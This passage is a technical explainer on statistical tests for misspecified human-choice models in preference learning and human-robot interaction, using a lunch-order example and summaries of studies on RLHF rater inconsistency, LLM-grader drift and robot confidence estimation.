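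The second statistic, a common default, is useless here because at r = 0 the model gives every order a probability of 0.5, so any 100 orders get the same score. A tester therefore needs some idea of what might be wrong with the model. Known departures from the Boltzmann model suggest statistics to try, such as the length of runs of the same choice, or how many choices a new option takes from similar options. But a tester who tries 20 independent statistics at the 5% level should expect the model to fail one by chance, even if it is right.

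### Why using the data twice is lenient

Statisticians call this procedure a posterior predictive check. Moran, Blei and Ranganath trace its history in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism* (2019). In 1980 George Box compared real data with data simulated from the prior, and in 1984 Donald Rubin simulated from the posterior instead. In 1996 Gelman, Meng and Stern extended the method to statistics that depend on the model's unknown parameters as well as on the data. Testers often report the result as a p-value, the share of simulated datasets whose statistic is at least as large as the real data's.

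The check uses the real data twice, once to fit the model and once to test it. Fitting pulls the simulated datasets towards the real one, so the two can look alike even if the model is wrong. The overall share of salads is an extreme case. If the person had ordered 70 salads, the learner would have inferred r = 0.85, and the simulated datasets would have averaged about 70 salads too. When the model is right, a calibrated p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, but *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) notes that the check's p-values tend to bunch around 0.5 even then. Small p-values become too rare, so wrong models pass more easily.

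The remedy is to fit the model to one part of the data and test it on the rest. Moran and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of statistics, this gives calibrated p-values when there are enough data. *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022) independently proved the same. Moran and colleagues compare the held-out check with the ordinary one on a regression that has 100 unknown coefficients and only 50 data points. When the prior let the coefficients vary widely, the model overfitted, and the held-out check rejected it but the ordinary check did not. Other statisticians had proposed correcting the p-values afterwards, but Moran and colleagues show that such corrections can fix the rate of false alarms without making the check any better at detecting a wrong model.

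Holding data out makes the test less sensitive. Suppose the tester fits the learner to a random half of the lunches and tests it on the other half, which has the same proportions. The gap is still 0.6, but its spread rises to 0.14, so the gap is 4.2 standard deviations from zero instead of 6. Holding data out also doesn't make a poor statistic useful. The overall share of salads still reveals no error, because half of the held-out orders are salads, as the model predicts. The gap revealed the error on the full data because the learner cannot fit it by adjusting a single r, so using the same data for fitting and testing made hardly any difference.

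### Consistency between choices

Economists have a test that assumes no formula for how people choose. If a person buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another, they reveal that they like the first at least as much. If the second was cheaper, they reveal that they like the first more, because they could have bought the second and had money left over. The generalized axiom of revealed preference requires that no chain of such choices contradict itself. By Afriat's theorem, purchases satisfy the axiom exactly when some utility function explains all of them. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes using this theorem to evaluate AI models without labelled answers.

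Suppose a person spends 12 a week. In the first week a salad costs 2 and a doughnut costs 1, and they buy five salads and two doughnuts. In the second week the prices are reversed, and they buy two salads and five doughnuts. Each week they could have bought the other week's bundle for 9, so their choices imply that each bundle is better than the other. Afriat's efficiency index measures how serious this contradiction is. The tester counts another bundle as affordable only if it cost no more than a certain fraction of the budget, and the index is the largest fraction at which the contradiction disappears. Here it is 9/12, or 0.75. A perfectly consistent person scores 1, but the index can also equal 1 when the axiom fails, if a rejected bundle would have cost exactly the whole budget. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) computed the index for a language model from 25 decisions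 in each of several areas.

For a value learner, the index has two weaknesses. Someone who gives in to temptation every time scores 1, because their choices are perfectly consistent. And a Boltzmann chooser sometimes makes mistakes, so a score below 1 is no evidence against the Boltzmann model. The tester can address the second weakness with a predictive check that compares the person's score with the scores of simulated Boltzmann choosers.

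Comparisons of chatbot answers involve no prices, but testers can look for cycles instead. The Bradley-Terry model implies weak stochastic transitivity: if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least half the time. Most tests assume this holds and look for evidence against it. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, points out that finding no such evidence doesn't show that preferences are transitive, and reverses the test so that it assumes transitivity fails until the data show otherwise. Showing that transitivity holds takes a lot of data. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60 times out of 100, those 300 comparisons give a test statistic of 4.0, just short of the 4.23 needed at the 5% level. The test also requires the same number of comparisons for every pair, which few preference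 datasets have.

Language models now supply many preference labels, so their consistency matters too. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports that, when judging long answers to questions, GPT-4o contradicted itself 4.7% of the time, Llama-4 12.2% and Gemini-2.5 15.3%. These rates are hard to interpret without a predicted rate to compare them with. For example, a Bradley-Terry chooser that judges each pair of three equally good answers once will produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

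*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests whether language models' choices satisfy a strong form of transitivity. If a model picks A over B more than half the time, and B over C more than half the time, it must pick A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Any choice model that gives each option one score plus independent random noise satisfies this condition, whatever the shape of the noise. The language models violated it more than chance would explain in nearly every combination of model and dataset, so changing β or the shape of the Boltzmann curve would not have fixed the fit.

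Choices can meet both conditions and still not fit the Bradley-Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues prove that comparisons fit the model exactly when the odds of each result are a ratio of two scores, so the odds must multiply. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at odds of 2 to 1, A must beat C at odds of 4 to 1, or 80% of the time. If A beat C only 67% of the time, there would be no cycle and the stronger condition would hold, but the Bradley-Terry model would be wrong.

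Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, test for all such departures together. They fit the scores w to half of the comparisons and use the other half to estimate

$$\sum_{(i,j)} \big(p_{ij} - \sigma(w_i - w_j)\big)^2$$

where p_ij is the real probability that i beats j. To find out how large this sum can get by chance, they simulate many datasets from Bradley-Terry models and take the value that 95% of them stay below. The method is close to a held-out predictive check with total misfit as its statistic.

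They applied the test to votes from a public leaderboard where people compare two chatbots' answers, and repeated it with many random splits. About 10% of the splits exceeded the threshold with only a few chatbots, and about 60% did with 21. They suggest that rankings of about nine chatbots at a time are reasonably accurate. Their data also record which chatbot's answer came first, so a habit of favouring the first answer would count as misfit. The test doesn't identify which departure from the model caused the failure. Adding chatbots also changes the amount of data as well as the fit, so the rise from 10% to 60% doesn't measure how much worse the model became.

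### Adding an option

The Boltzmann model predicts that adding an option does not change the ratio between the probabilities of choosing any two others. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Jerry Hausman and Daniel McFadden tested it by fitting the model with and without one of the options and comparing the two sets of estimates, which should differ only by chance if the prediction holds.

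The test needs far more data than the lunch check did. In the earlier example, adding soup changed the ratio of salads to doughnuts from 4:1 to 2.75:1. With 50 orders from each menu, that difference is only 0.7 standard errors. Reaching two standard errors takes about 370 orders from each menu, and even then the test would miss the change about half the time. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) reports that Duncan Luce, who introduced the axiom, estimated that a reliable test would take thousands of choices.

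The standard tests have also done badly in simulations described by Seshadri and Ugander, often rejecting data that satisfied the prediction, even in extremely large samples, and often accepting data that violated it. Seshadri and Ugander's own result partly explains why. People can depart from the prediction in a different way on every possible menu, so a test that must catch any departure needs a number of choices at least proportional to √d, where d is the sum of the sizes of all the menus. For 30 dishes, √d is about 127,000 if every possible menu is included and about 29 if only two-dish menus are. A tester should therefore look for departures on the menus the system will actually use.

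### A test without simulation

Halbert White proposed a test in 1982 that needs neither simulated data nor a rival model. It compares two measures of how much each choice reveals about r. The first is how sharply the log-likelihood curves at the best estimate, and the second is the average squared slope of each choice's log-likelihood at the same point. The two agree on average when the model is right, so a difference larger than chance allows means that the model is misspecified.

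The basic version cannot detect anything on the lunch data. The slope is +0.5 for each salad and −0.5 for each doughnut, so the squared slope is always 0.25, which equals the curvature. Fitting a single r to two dishes makes the two equal for any number of salads. If the tester adds up the slopes within each setting, the totals are +15 and −15. Each total squared is 225, while the model predicts 12.5. But a tester who knows to group the orders by setting could compare the shares directly instead. The grouped version is more useful for finding repeated mistakes, because orders that come in blocks of the same dish also produce totals that are too large.

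### Other settings and better predictors

Choices from a single environment may not reveal that a human model is wrong, so a stronger test is to fit the learner in one setting and predict choices in another. Fitting the learner to the 50 morning lunches gives r = +1.39, which predicts 40 salads in 50 counter orders. This prediction has a standard deviation of 4, which combines the uncertainty about r with the randomness of the orders. The person ordered 10 salads, 7.5 standard deviations below the prediction.

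Such a test detects any change between the settings, including real changes in what the person wants, but it misses any bias that is the same in both. If the doughnuts had been in sight on both occasions, the morning and counter orders might have matched even though they reflected a weakness rather than a preference.

All the tests so far ask whether the model is wrong, but not how much better another model could do. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, measure this with

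$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{error of a naive rule} - \text{error of the model}}{\text{error of a naive rule} - \text{lowest achievable error}}$$

The naive rule might be guessing at random. A lookup table estimates the lowest achievable error by predicting people's most common or average response to each situation in the training data. Comparing a model's error with this estimate helps distinguish a poor model from behaviour that is hard to predict. Cumulative prospect theory, a model of how people value gambles, had a mean squared error of 67, which is hard to interpret by itself, but it was 95% complete. The best model tested of how people try to imitate coin tosses was only 24% complete.

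In the lunch example, random guessing and the pooled Boltzmann model both have an average loss of 0.69 per order, while a lookup table that records the setting has a loss of 0.50. The model's completeness is therefore 0, even though it predicts the overall share of salads perfectly. If nobody had recorded the setting, the lookup table would also have a loss of 0.69, and the choices would seem random. Fudenberg and colleagues stress that completeness depends on the recorded features and the chosen dataset. A lookup table also needs many choices in each situation, so it would not work for chatbot answers, where nearly every prompt is new. A large neural network could replace it, but the network may fall short of the best possible prediction, which would make the human model look more complete than it is.

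A model can also be complete because it is flexible enough to fit anything, so a good fit is informative only if the model could easily have failed to fit. With a separate r for each setting, the Boltzmann model is 100% complete on the lunch data, but it would also be 100% complete on any other orders of two dishes. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore reports completeness together with restrictiveness, a measure of how much conceivable behaviour the model rules out. *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (2026) applies the same idea to AI systems that predict economic choices by running them on simulated data that follow many different rules.

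*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reviews several problems involving risk and cooperation in which flexible predictors did no better than economic models, and others in which they did much better. A flexible predictor that does better shows that the human model misses something, but it cannot replace the human model. In the experiment by Shah and colleagues, the network that predicted behaviour better inferred useless rewards.

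### Influences that nobody recorded

The records included the setting of each lunch, so a tester could use it. Often, though, the relevant fact is missing. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is not among the learner's inputs, such as who the rater was, what instructions they had or what mood they were in.

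They prove that when every pair of options is compared equally often, a Bradley-Terry learner ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average probability of beating another option. This ranking can differ from a ranking by average value. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college applications, and most users come from rich families and would rather not read about a grant for poor students. Suppose the information is worth −1 to 80% of users and +10 to the other 20%. Its average value is +1.2, but four out of five users prefer an answer without it, so the learner gives it a low score.

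Their method replaces each option's single score with a distribution of scores. In one version, each answer has a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability that a beats b is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a) - \mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2 + s(b)^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like σ. A second version gives each answer a probability for each of several fixed scores. Neither spread stands for uncertainty due to limited data, so it doesn't vanish as the data grow. To summarise a dataset, the researchers compute r², the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers' means. (This has nothing to do with r, the value of the salad minus the value of the doughnut.) A low r² suggests that something unrecorded affects the scores.

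To test this, they used a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They trained the method on each group's choices separately, then on both together without labels showing which group had made each choice.

| Training data | r², mean and spread | r², fixed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
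| Both together | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, r² was lowest for the mixed data, as it should be. But an r² of 0.53 came from mixed instructions in one version and from a single instruction in the other, so no fixed threshold can show that there is a problem. A tester needs to compare the result with r² for a similar dataset that doesn't have the suspected problem. Careless raters can also lower r², because Siththaranjan and colleagues count random error as a form of hidden context.

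The distributions also help identify individual answers that deserve a closer look. Some prompts try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The two groups of raters would judge the resulting answers differently, since one group rated helpfulness and the other harmlessness. With ordinary training on the mixed data, the reward model rated the harmful answer higher for 25% of these prompts. The fixed-score version rated it higher for 32% when the researchers compared means, but for 13% when they compared the lowest 1% of each distribution, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary prompts.

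The method would not have helped with the lunches if nobody had recorded the setting. When choices between two dishes are split evenly, a model with equal means fits them perfectly, whatever the spreads are. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that when context is hidden, even unlimited comparisons are not always enough to determine which option is better on average.

Asking the same person the same question twice gives more direct evidence. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two datasets of human ratings for people who had scored the same or similar material more than once. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Another, rating how harmful prompts were, gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

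In the dataset on harm, 36% of the repeated judgements differed by at least 15 points out of 100. That overstates the inconsistency, because more than half of them concerned pairs in which one prompt really was more harmful. For pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, 29% of judgements differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. That is still a lot of variation for a model that gives each prompt one score and treats any deviation from it as noise.

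Less consistent raters also gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that the errors don't average out. The difference in scores could partly be an effect of the scale, since someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing inconsistent raters might then favour harsh raters over careful ones, and nobody has shown that it leads to better reward models. These checks also miss people who consistently misunderstand the question, such as a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "reassuring".

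### Too much data and too little

Every model of human choice is at least slightly wrong, so with enough data a good test will reject all of them. Suppose a person orders 100,000 lunches, half in each setting, and takes the salad 80% of the time in the morning and 78% at the counter. The gap is 7.8 standard deviations, which is stronger evidence against a single r than the original 100 lunches gave. But the separate estimates of r are +1.39 and +1.27, and a system would serve salad under either one.

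With little data, a wrong model can pass the test. If the person orders five lunches in each setting, choosing salad four times in the morning and once at the counter, the shares are the same as in the original example, but the chi-squared value is 3.6, below the 5% threshold. The pooled model therefore passes, although it is just as wrong about the person.

A p-value therefore cannot replace the fifth step, judging how the misfit affects the reward. For two dishes, this only requires checking the sign of r. For longer sequences of actions, the tester can use Skalse and Abate's distance to compare the rewards that each repair produces. This distance is small only when acting on one reward loses little of the other. The size of the misfit is not a safe substitute for these checks, because a flexible learner with a slightly wrong discount factor can fit behaviour perfectly and still reverse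 a preference.

*Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) shows that with n items, a departure from the model proportional to 1/√n can be enough to make the model's ranking differ from the ranking by average win rate. With k comparisons of every pair, the smallest departure that a test can reliably detect is proportional to 1/√(nk). With enough comparisons, a test can therefore detect departures smaller than the ones known to change the ranking. The theorems leave the constants open, so they don't determine how many comparisons are enough in practice.

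### Testing while the data arrive

The tests so far assume that the tester decides in advance how much data to collect and tests it once. A developer with a stream of new choices will want to test often and stop at the first sign of trouble. With an ordinary p-value, each test is another chance for a random fluctuation to push the p-value below 5%. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) found that a common industry practice, repeating a standard test on the latest data whenever a new observation arrives, raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

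Tests based on betting avoid this. Suppose a learner has settled on r = 0, and new orders arrive in the same proportions as before. Beforehand, the tester writes down a rival prediction of 80% salads in the morning and 20% at the counter. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and bets it all on every order, at odds that would be fair if the learner were right. An order of the dish that the rival prediction makes more likely multiplies the stake by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and an order of the other dish multiplies it by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. If the learner is right, the two dishes are equally likely and the average multiplier is 1, so the tester cannot expect to gain. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that, if the learner is right, the chance of such a stake *ever* reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check the stake after every order and reject the model as soon as it reaches 20.

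With the lunch proportions, that takes about 16 orders. After 100 orders, the stake equals the probability ratio calculated earlier, about 230 million. To test every constant r at once, the tester can divide the probability under the rival by the probability under the best-fitting constant r so far. The guarantee still holds, and the result after 100 orders is the same because the best constant r is 0.

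Statisticians call the running stake an e-process. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) requires that, if the model is right, an e-process has an expected value of at most 1 whenever the tester stops, even if the tester uses the data so far to decide when to stop.

Li used e-processes to monitor language models that grade the answers of other AI systems. When the grades fall, the answers may have become worse, or the grader may have changed. To tell these apart, Li had the current grader regularly rescore a fixed set of answers that also had human scores. Changes in the systems being graded cannot affect these answers, so a change in the gap between the grader's scores and the human ones must come from the grader. When Li switched the grader from one Gemini model to another, the method detected the switch in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the systems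 being graded. When Li gave the grader stricter instructions, the method correctly identified the grader as the cause in 110 of 120 runs. Because the method detects only changes, it will miss a grader that has been wrong in the same way from the start.

Li also found an effect much like the one in the lunch data. When a mild drop in quality affected only one topic, a single monitor for all topics never detected it at any tested budget, but separate monitors for each topic did. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) builds a similar betting test into a self-modifying AI agent to detect when the agent's reward model has drifted.

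Continuous tests still depend on a good choice of rival, though the rival need not be exactly right. *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (2026) shows that evidence for a correction accumulates as long as the correction predicts better than the current model. A bet on 70% and 30% at lunch would grow almost as fast as the bet on 80% and 20%. But a rival that exaggerates the error can fail completely. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives an example in which the true probability is 55% and the tester bets on 80%. If the person at lunch took the favoured dish 55% of the time, that bet would lose about 14% of its stake per order in the long run. An early lucky run could still take the stake to 20, but about nine times in ten the tester would never reject the wrong model. Testers can protect themselves by spreading the stake over several rivals, or by adjusting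 each bet to the results so far, as long as they place it before seeing the next choice.

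## Watching for misfit during interaction

A robot that shares a room with someone has to choose its next move before a betting test can reach a conclusion. Many robots predict people's movements with the same Boltzmann model that value learners use, and a few seconds of bad predictions can cause a collision. Several research groups therefore estimate β while the person is acting and use it as a running measure of how well the model works.

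*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) calls this use of β "model confidence". β normally describes the person, with a low value meaning that they choose carelessly. In this paper, it describes how well the robot's model fits the person. For example, someone might sensibly walk around a coffee spill that the robot can't see. The robot predicts a straight path, so the detour looks random under its model. The β that best explains the person's steps falls, and the robot's predictions become more uncertain.

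In their model, a person walks towards a goal, and the value of each step is the negative of the sum of its length and the distance remaining afterwards. If the goal is 5 metres away, a one-metre step sideways makes the whole journey 1.1 metres longer than a one-metre step straight ahead. The model makes the sideways step about 60,000 times less likely than the straight one at β = 10, but almost equally likely at β = 0.05.

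In Steinhardt and Evans's example of Alice putting off her task, a high level of noise hid the error in the learner's human model. The method here relies on the same effect, but the system treats high noise as a warning that its human model may be wrong.

### Inferring reward and confidence together

If the learner doesn't know the reward function either, it can infer both at once. It gives a probability to every combination of reward function r and confidence β, and updates all of them after each choice:

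$$b'(r, \beta) \;\propto\; P(\text{choice} \mid r, \beta)\; b(r, \beta)$$

Here b is the learner's belief before the choice and b′ its belief afterwards. If one reward function explains the behaviour well, probability collects on that function together with a high β. If none does, probability moves to low values of β for all of them. At β = 0, every reward function predicts the same random choices, so the behaviour leaves the learner's beliefs about the reward as they were. (A low β makes the person look more random, whereas tempering keeps the human model and counts the data for less.)

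A low β is a sign of misfit only if every reward function has the same size. At lunch, only the product of β and r affects the choice, so if r could take any size, a low β might mean only that the learner had paired it with a large r. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) therefore requires the squares of the reward weights to add up to 1. With a single weight, as at lunch, r must be +1 or −1. The morning orders alone then give r = +1 with β = 1.39, and the counter orders alone give r = −1 with the same β.

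The full update is practical only when there are few possibilities. Fisac and colleagues found that about ten values of β, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, were enough. When there are too many reward functions to list, they suggest keeping a single best estimate of the reward and updating only the belief about β.

A model can also fit well for a while, then fail, then fit again. Ordinary Bayesian updating copes badly with this, because it gives old observations the same weight as new ones. Fisac and colleagues add a forgetting step that pulls the belief slightly back towards equal probabilities between observations. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, write such a step as

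$$b_{\text{next}}(\beta) = (1 - \varepsilon)\, b(\beta) + \varepsilon\, b_0(\beta)$$

where b₀ is the belief the learner started with and ε is a small number.

Suppose a learner is sure that r = +1, considers only β = 0 and β = 1.39, and starts with even odds between them. Each salad multiplies the odds of the higher β by 1.6, and each doughnut multiplies them by 0.4. The person places the 50 morning orders first, then the 50 counter orders, then goes back to ordering in the morning. The rarer dish comes last in each group of five orders. "Confidence" in the table is the probability the learner assigns to the higher β.

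| | No forgetting | ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence in the first 50 mornings | Over 99.9% | 93% |
| Counter orders until confidence falls below 10% | 18 | 4 |
| Later morning orders until confidence is above 50% again | 113 | 8 |

Forgetting lets the learner detect the change and recover from it much faster. It also makes the learner oversensitive to single choices, so one doughnut on an ordinary morning cuts its confidence from 93% to 80%.

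### A quadcopter near a walking person

Fisac and colleagues tested the method with a quadcopter drone that had to cross a room where a person was walking. Its planner rejected any point on a path where the predicted chance of a collision was above 1%. This limit applies to the riskiest moment of the path, so the risk over the whole path can be higher. They acknowledge that this is optimistic, and rely on the quadcopter constantly replanning as its predictions change.

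The researchers recorded 16 people walking once in each of three settings, for a total of 48 walks. In the first, the robot's model included the person's goal, and nothing was in the way. In the second, the person had to avoid a coffee spill that was missing from the model. In the third, the person walked to two goals that were in the model and then to one that wasn't. The researchers replayed each recording while a simulated quadcopter flew to its target. The quadcopter used a fixed β of 0.05, a fixed β of 10 or an inferred β.

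| What the robot did not know | Closest distance to the person | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
| The coffee spill | Largest with inferred β | Shortest with inferred β |
| The third goal | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter with inferred β |

The robot with β fixed at 10 did badly near the spill because it kept predicting that the person would walk straight ahead. The robot with β fixed at 0.05 should have been the cautious one, but it also came closer to the person than the robot that inferred β. This is probably because it predicted random steps. Someone who steps at random tends to stay near where they started, so the robot would underestimate how far a person walking steadily will get. A low β therefore doesn't necessarily make a robot safer, even though it makes the robot less certain.

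In these settings, inferring β improved results when the model was wrong and did not worsen them when it was right. The people in the recordings could not react to the quadcopter, which fits the method's assumption that people don't react to it. The paper also reports flying a real quadcopter near a person, but this was a demonstration and did not compare the three methods.

### Demonstrations to a robot arm

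A quadcopter only has to predict people, so a wrong reward function matters only if it makes those predictions worse. Bobu and colleagues applied the method to a robot that has to learn what a person wants. They asked 12 people to guide a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf, past a laptop, to a table. The robot's reward functions had three features: the efficiency of the movement, the cup's distance from the table and the cup's distance from the laptop. The robot considered 19 combinations of weights and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100.

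The researchers told people what to aim for, so they knew whether the robot's reward hypothesis space contained the right answer.

| What people aimed for | Could the robot represent it? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights, with a high β |
| Keeping the cup away from their own body | No | No clear weights, with a low β |
| The same, with the person in a different position | No | From some demonstrations, avoiding the laptop, with a high β |
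| Keeping the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from one demonstration, but the right weights from all 12 |

The first two rows show the method working as intended. In the first, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β individually. But two people had brought the cup too close to the laptop, and when the robot combined all 12 demonstrations, the most probable β was about 1, compared with 100 for a single good demonstration. The estimate fell this far even though nothing was missing from the reward space. Bobu and colleagues say that the absolute value of β has no universal meaning, and suggest using simulated demonstrations to decide what counts as low for each task.

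In the third row, correlated features made a wrong hypothesis look right. From the new position, some paths that kept the cup away from the person's body also kept it away from the laptop. The robot could represent distance from the laptop but not from the body, so it inferred with high confidence that people cared about the laptop. Other people took a short path past the laptop, and their demonstrations gave a low β. Combining all 12 demonstrations reduced the robot's confidence, but avoiding the laptop remained slightly more likely than the other explanations. This failure is more dangerous than the other one, because a system that relies on β would have no reason to ask what the person meant.

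In the last row, an unnatural feature made a correct hypothesis look wrong. The robot measured closeness to the table by adding up the cup's distance from it over the whole movement. By that measure, the best path drops straight down to the table and then slides along it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which seems a reasonable way to keep it near the table, but the robot treated this as a poor attempt. More demonstrations solved the problem in this case, since people's errors still favoured the right feature over the others.

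### Judging a correction by its effort

People also correct a robot while it is moving, for instance by pushing its arm. The robot must respond almost immediately, so it cannot consider every combination of weights and β. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) introduced a shortcut based on effort, which the 2020 paper develops further.

Suppose a robot carrying a cup accounts for the cup's distance from the table but not from people. Someone pushes the arm sideways, away from their body, and the arm also dips a little. A robot that learns from every push would conclude that the person wants the cup lower. But they could have lowered the cup just as far with much less force by pushing straight down. The extra effort suggests that the person wanted something else.

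To turn this into a number, the method considers all the pushes that would have had the same effect on the features the robot knows about. They all score the same on those features, so the unknown reward weights cancel out and only the effort differs. The model assumes that people favour the easier pushes, and more strongly when β is high. With a standard approximation for the sum over all possible pushes, the most likely value of β is

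$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,\big(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\big)}$$

where u is the person's push, u* is the easiest push with the same effect, ‖·‖² measures effort, λ sets how much people dislike effort, and k is the number of independent directions in which a push can act. For an arm with seven joints and λ = 1, a push with an effort of 10 gives an estimate of 3.5 if the easiest equivalent takes 9, and 0.5 if it takes 3.

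The researchers tested this on 12 people, none of whom had given the demonstrations. They asked each person to correct the cup's angle, its distance from the table or its distance from their body. Afterwards, they analysed the same pushes with and without the relevant feature in the robot's model, so that the model could account for each push in one case but not the other. The estimates of β were significantly higher when the feature was included (F(1,521) = 9.9, p = 0.0017).

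The effect is statistically clear but small. Judging from the F value, the robot's knowledge of the feature accounted for only about 2% of the variation in the estimates. Pushes that the robot could not explain gave estimates close to zero, while those it could explain gave a wide range, since some people pushed more accurately than others. A high estimate is therefore good evidence that the robot understands the correction, but a low one may only mean that the person pushed clumsily.

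The robot compares each estimate with those from the recorded pushes and works out the probability that it can explain the new push. It changes its reward weights less when that probability is low, rather than using a cut-off. In a further study, 12 people used both this method and one that learned fully from every push. The robot started with a wrong path, carrying the cup too high or at the wrong angle, and participants saw the correct path before they began. In half of the tasks, the robot had no feature for what they had to correct.

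| | Robot knew the feature | Robot lacked the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Regret (distance from the desired result) | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Significantly lower with inferred β (p = 0.001) |
| Total change in the reward weights | No significant difference (p = 0.16) | Significantly smaller with inferred β (p = 0.0025) |

Participants also noticed less unintended learning with the new method, though they did not find the robot significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. That makes sense, because the robot has no feature for the cup's angle and so can't learn to keep the cup upright. The method only prevents it from learning something false about the height.

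The test was also favourable to the method because the robot could interpret its estimates using earlier pushes that the researchers had labelled as explainable or not. They could label these pushes only because they had told people what to correct. The labelled pushes came from the same kind of robot and included the same two corrections. A robot in someone's home would not have those labels, and Bobu and colleagues could not yet calibrate the method automatically.

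### How quickly confidence can fall

β can protect people only if it falls soon enough. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (Bajcsy, Siththaranjan et al., 2021) calculates the shortest time in which a robot could detect that its model of a person was failing. The robot's model predicted that a person in a bookshop would walk to the door. The robot considered only β = 0 and β = 1, and observed the person every 0.45 seconds. To detect the failure, it had to assign a 90% probability to β = 0.

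When the robot started with even odds, detection took 0.9 to 2.7 seconds, or two to six observations, even if the person moved in the most revealing way possible. At the assumed walking speed of 0.6 metres a second, the person would cover 0.5 to 1.6 metres in that time. Detection was fastest in the open space near the door, where the person could walk directly away from it. In a cramped corner, every available step was consistent with both heading for the door and going somewhere else.

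It took longer still if the robot began with high confidence in its model. A robot that starts at even odds needs evidence of 9 to 1 to become 90% sure that its model is wrong, but one that starts 90% sure that the model is right needs evidence of 81 to 1. The forgetting step helps by limiting how sure the robot can become during a long run of good predictions. Bajcsy and colleagues recommend that robots stay more cautious in confined spaces, where low confidence takes longest to develop. They also point out that these are best cases, so a robot that replans more slowly than this cannot react in time.

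### From confidence to safety guarantees

The quadcopter with β fixed at 0.05 suggests that a prediction of random steps is a poor basis for a safety guarantee. Nakamura and Bansal instead calculate every position that a person could reach within the next three seconds, given a range of possible actions, and widen the range when confidence falls. The person in their work is a driver, and a neural network called Trajectron++ predicts the mean and variance of the driver's steering and acceleration. The method divides the variance by β, which ranges from 0.03 to 1, so at the lowest confidence the standard deviation is 5.8 times what the network predicted.

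Recalculating the reachable positions after every change in β would take too long, so Nakamura and Bansal train another network in advance to predict them for any range of actions. Each query takes about 4 milliseconds. They tested the system on two recorded traffic scenes, in which a simulated self-driving car approached a junction at 21 metres a second. The table shows how far the car was from the stop line when it detected a possible collision.

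| What the other driver did | With inferred confidence | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Made a U-turn from the far lane | 52 m | 10 m |
| Drove past a stop sign | 48 m | 6 m |

With inferred confidence, the car braked moderately and stopped before the line both times. Without it, the car braked as hard as it could and still crashed. At that speed, stopping takes at least 22 metres.

These two scenes show what the method can do but not how often it would help. Nakamura and Bansal chose them because the predictor was likely to fail there, and they adjusted the lowest allowed β by hand until the car was safe in both. The guarantee also doesn't cover everything a driver might do. For each control, the range of actions covers only the central 7.5% of the predicted distribution, and at the lowest confidence the widened range covers about 41% of the original distribution. The calculation covers many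 more paths than those percentages suggest, because it allows the driver to stay at the edge of the range for the full three seconds.

The lowest allowed β also affects how fast confidence returns. When the driver does exactly what the network predicted, the odds in favour of high confidence rise by a factor of one over the lowest β, which is 33 for a minimum of 0.03 but only 10 for a minimum of 0.1. This fits Nakamura and Bansal's finding that confidence in the predictor recovered more slowly with a higher minimum. Raising the minimum to make the car less cautious when confidence is lowest therefore also makes the low confidence last longer.

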